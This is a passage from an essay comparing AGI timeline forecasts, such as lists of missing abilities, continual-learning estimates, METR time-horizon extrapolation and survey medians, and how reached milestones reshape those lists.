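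Lifland's team defends the idea of accelerating growth, though not these exact numbers. An AI that outperforms people on tasks of every length has no finite time horizon, so the trend must eventually go to infinity. This is a good reason to expect growth to accelerate at some point, but it doesn't show that the acceleration had begun by 2025.

After feedback, Lifland moved his median under the gaps method from 2028 to 2030 in May 2025. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) drops the list of gaps. It extrapolates time horizons and adds the effects of automating AI research and of limited computing power. Its median for the superhuman coder was about 2032, compared with 2027 to 2028 for the earlier models. One author said in a reply on the project's blog that his own estimate had moved less, from 2027 to 2029.

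Comparing the new model with the simpler of the old ones, the team attributes about two of the five years to a smaller speed-up from AI before the superhuman coder arrives. The old model had a bug that exaggerated this speed-up, and it did not account for software improvements getting harder to find. Slower expected growth in computing power and staff added another year, as did counting the computing power that experiments need. The last year came mostly from new estimates of how time horizons grow. The team had not added or removed any milestones, and it says that better modelling changed its views more than new evidence did.

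The original list can still be compared with events. Lifland and Jurkovic expected that an AI at their starting point would need substantial supervision on real eight-hour tasks but would sometimes do hours of work almost alone. OpenAI's "research intern" of September 2026 closely matches this, since people had to step in on more than half of its successful tasks of four to eight hours. If the gaps are counted from that date, the totals in the table give mid-2029 for Jurkovic, early 2030 for Lifland and late 2032 for FutureSearch, without any speed-up from AI. The comparison is rough because AI may already have partly crossed some of the later gaps.

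### Dates for continual learning

In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) assessed how large an advance was needed in each area where GPT-5 had lost marks under *A Definition of AGI*, which Khoja co-wrote. Their scale ran from "business-as-usual" research and engineering, through a "standard breakthrough" like the first reasoning models of 2024, to a "paradigm shift" like pre-trained transformers. They concluded that continual learning needed a standard breakthrough and that business-as-usual work would probably close every other gap.

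Khoja and Hiscott based their argument about ordinary work mainly on how fast scores were rising. On part of SPACE, a test of spatial reasoning, GPT-4o scored 43.8% in May 2024 and GPT-5 scored 70.8% in August 2025, while people averaged 88.9%. At that pace, models would match people in another ten months. But on IntPhys 2, which tests whether a model can tell that a video is physically impossible, the best models did only slightly better than chance. With no rising trend to extend, they relied on general progress, "a tide that lifts many boats". In effect, they assumed a shared solution for everything except continual learning.

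Khoja estimated a 50% chance that a company would publicly release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. Long-term memory storage is worth 10% of the score, so even a model that was perfect at everything else would need more than half marks there to score above 95%. Khoja must therefore have put the chance that continual learning would reach that level by the end of 2028 at 50% or more.

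His two probabilities also imply that the chance of success in a given month rises over time. If it stayed constant, a 50% chance by the end of 2028 would become 68% by the end of 2030, but he gave 80%. The monthly chance would rise if researchers were steadily getting closer, which suggests that he wasn't expecting a lucky breakthrough that could come at any time.

In a later note on his essay with Hiscott, Khoja said the latest models had made him more confident in the forecast, and he kept both dates. Progress toward the forecast is hard to check because, in August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Models' understanding of pictures has not caught up with people's as quickly as the SPACE scores suggested. GPT-6 Astra still did far worse than people on the October 2026 test of everyday visual judgement. In *Do we already have AGI?*,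 Benjamin Todd also doubts that a perfect score would be enough, because some missing abilities are hard to build a benchmark for.

Patel gives later dates for the same missing ability. In December 2025, he expected that human-level continual learning might take five to ten years after the first products labelled as continual learning, which would mean 2031 to 2036 if those products appeared in 2026. Both his forecast and Khoja's could come true, because they disagree partly about what the milestone requires. Khoja's forecast would be met by an AI that scores a little over half marks on tests such as remembering a user's correction, while Patel wants an AI that improves at a job over six months as a person would.

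Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters behind AI 2027, is unimpressed by most claims about what current methods lack, because AI has overcome one supposed limitation after another for ten years. In *AI Futures Model*, he makes an exception for continual learning and data efficiency. He thinks AI may match humans in both within a few years, but he is unsure. He also suspects that AI could automate AI research without either of them. Models could keep huge files of notes, developers could update their weights regularly, and a model could learn from all its copies at once. The faster research would then deliver the missing breakthroughs, which could include continual learning.

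Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, said on Patel's podcast in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. When Patel asked what the bottlenecks were, Karpathy answered, "Actually making it work." This suggests that years of engineering would remain even if no ideas were missing. Hassabis expects AGI sooner, as early as 2028 according to 24matins, though in January 2026 he thought it might need one or two big breakthroughs. The number of missing ideas therefore doesn't explain why their dates differ.

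### Forecasts without a list

A forecaster can avoid listing missing abilities by extending a trend. In "Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models" (May 2026), METR gives Claude Mythos Preview a time horizon of at least 16 hours at a 50% success rate, but warns that its tasks can't reliably measure longer horizons. In "When AI builds itself", Anthropic estimates that time horizons double roughly every four months. At that rate, a horizon of 16 hours in March 2026 would grow to a month of human work in spring 2027, a year in mid-2028 and ten years in the second half of 2029.

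The forecaster still has to decide what task length would amount to general AI. Lifland's 80% range for the time horizon a superhuman coder needs on METR's tasks ran from one month to 1,200 years. Extending the trend also assumes that no missing ability will slow it. People can finish year-long projects partly because they learn along the way. If models can't do the same, the lack of continual learning might first show up as slower growth in time horizons, after the trend had held for years.

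AI Futures Project says that extrapolating trends has a better record than intuition alone. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg used trends in computing power to predict human-level AI in the late 2020s, which now looks much more plausible than it did then. But Hans Moravec used a similar method in 1988 to predict it for 2010. Considering only the forecasts whose dates still look possible would overrate the method.

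Surveys and prediction platforms have moved towards earlier dates. Sarma and colleagues report that AI researchers' median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, between two rounds of a large survey held a year apart. In October 2022, the median date for general AI on the forecasting platform Metaculus was 2039. By July 2026 it was October 2032, so the expected wait had fallen from about 16 years to six.

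The Forecasting Research Institute's panels are more cautious. In "Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines" (June 2026), the median expert expects AGI in 2050, and the median superforecaster, someone with an excellent forecasting record, expects it in 2047. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100. The definition is demanding, since the AI must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute says that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

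Forecasts that use a list are not consistently later than forecasts that don't. Khoja's date is earlier than Metaculus's, while Russell's is much later than the expert panel's. Among the older models in Epoch AI's review, those based on broad historical patterns gave much later dates than those based on details such as computing power. Epoch AI suggests that the very late dates correspond to futures in which AI needs several unforeseen breakthroughs, which no list would include.

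### When a milestone falls

Sarma and colleagues warn that researchers have too few resolved AGI forecasts to judge how accurate forecasters are. Most of the dates above are still in the future. The individual milestones provide more evidence, although few of them came with dates.

AI has advanced quickly on some milestones. LLMs learned common sense about everyday text within a few years of Russell's book, and the best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from almost nothing to more than half in six months. Progress has been slower on lasting learning from experience, consistent answers and physical skill.

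Success also changed what people thought was missing. Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said at the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025 that AGI would come when AI could learn continuously, a gap the writer had never heard him mention. The essay compares AI to video game graphics. Players admired each new game's realism and noticed the cartoonish hair only after a later game made hair look real.

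The length of a list is a poor measure of the time remaining if reaching some milestones reveals others. Suppose four milestones are left and researchers reach one every five years. They will need 20 years if the list is complete. If every two milestones they reach reveal another, they will need to reach seven in all, which will take 35 years. If each one reveals another, the list will never get shorter.

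Continual learning was a known problem well before 2025, however, even if Altman had not emphasised it. Researchers had known about catastrophic forgetting for decades, and Clune's 2019 list of building blocks included learning continually. The gap became more prominent because models had become good enough for people to want them to do whole jobs. A forecaster who adds such an item is correcting a list that left out a known problem, so it would be unfair to dismiss every addition as moving the goalposts. The correction should probably make the forecast later.

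Reaching a milestone should affect a forecast because it leaves less to do and because it is evidence about how hard the remaining milestones are. The date should move a lot if the method that reached the milestone is also improving progress on the others, and less if it isn't. Khoja doesn't separate these effects in his note, since he became more confident in general but kept his dates. Lifland's dates moved mainly because he had corrected his model.

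Few forecasts tie a single milestone to a single year. Sholto Douglas's prediction about continual learning in 2026 does, but he worded it so loosely that it is unclear whether notes and long context windows count as continual learning.
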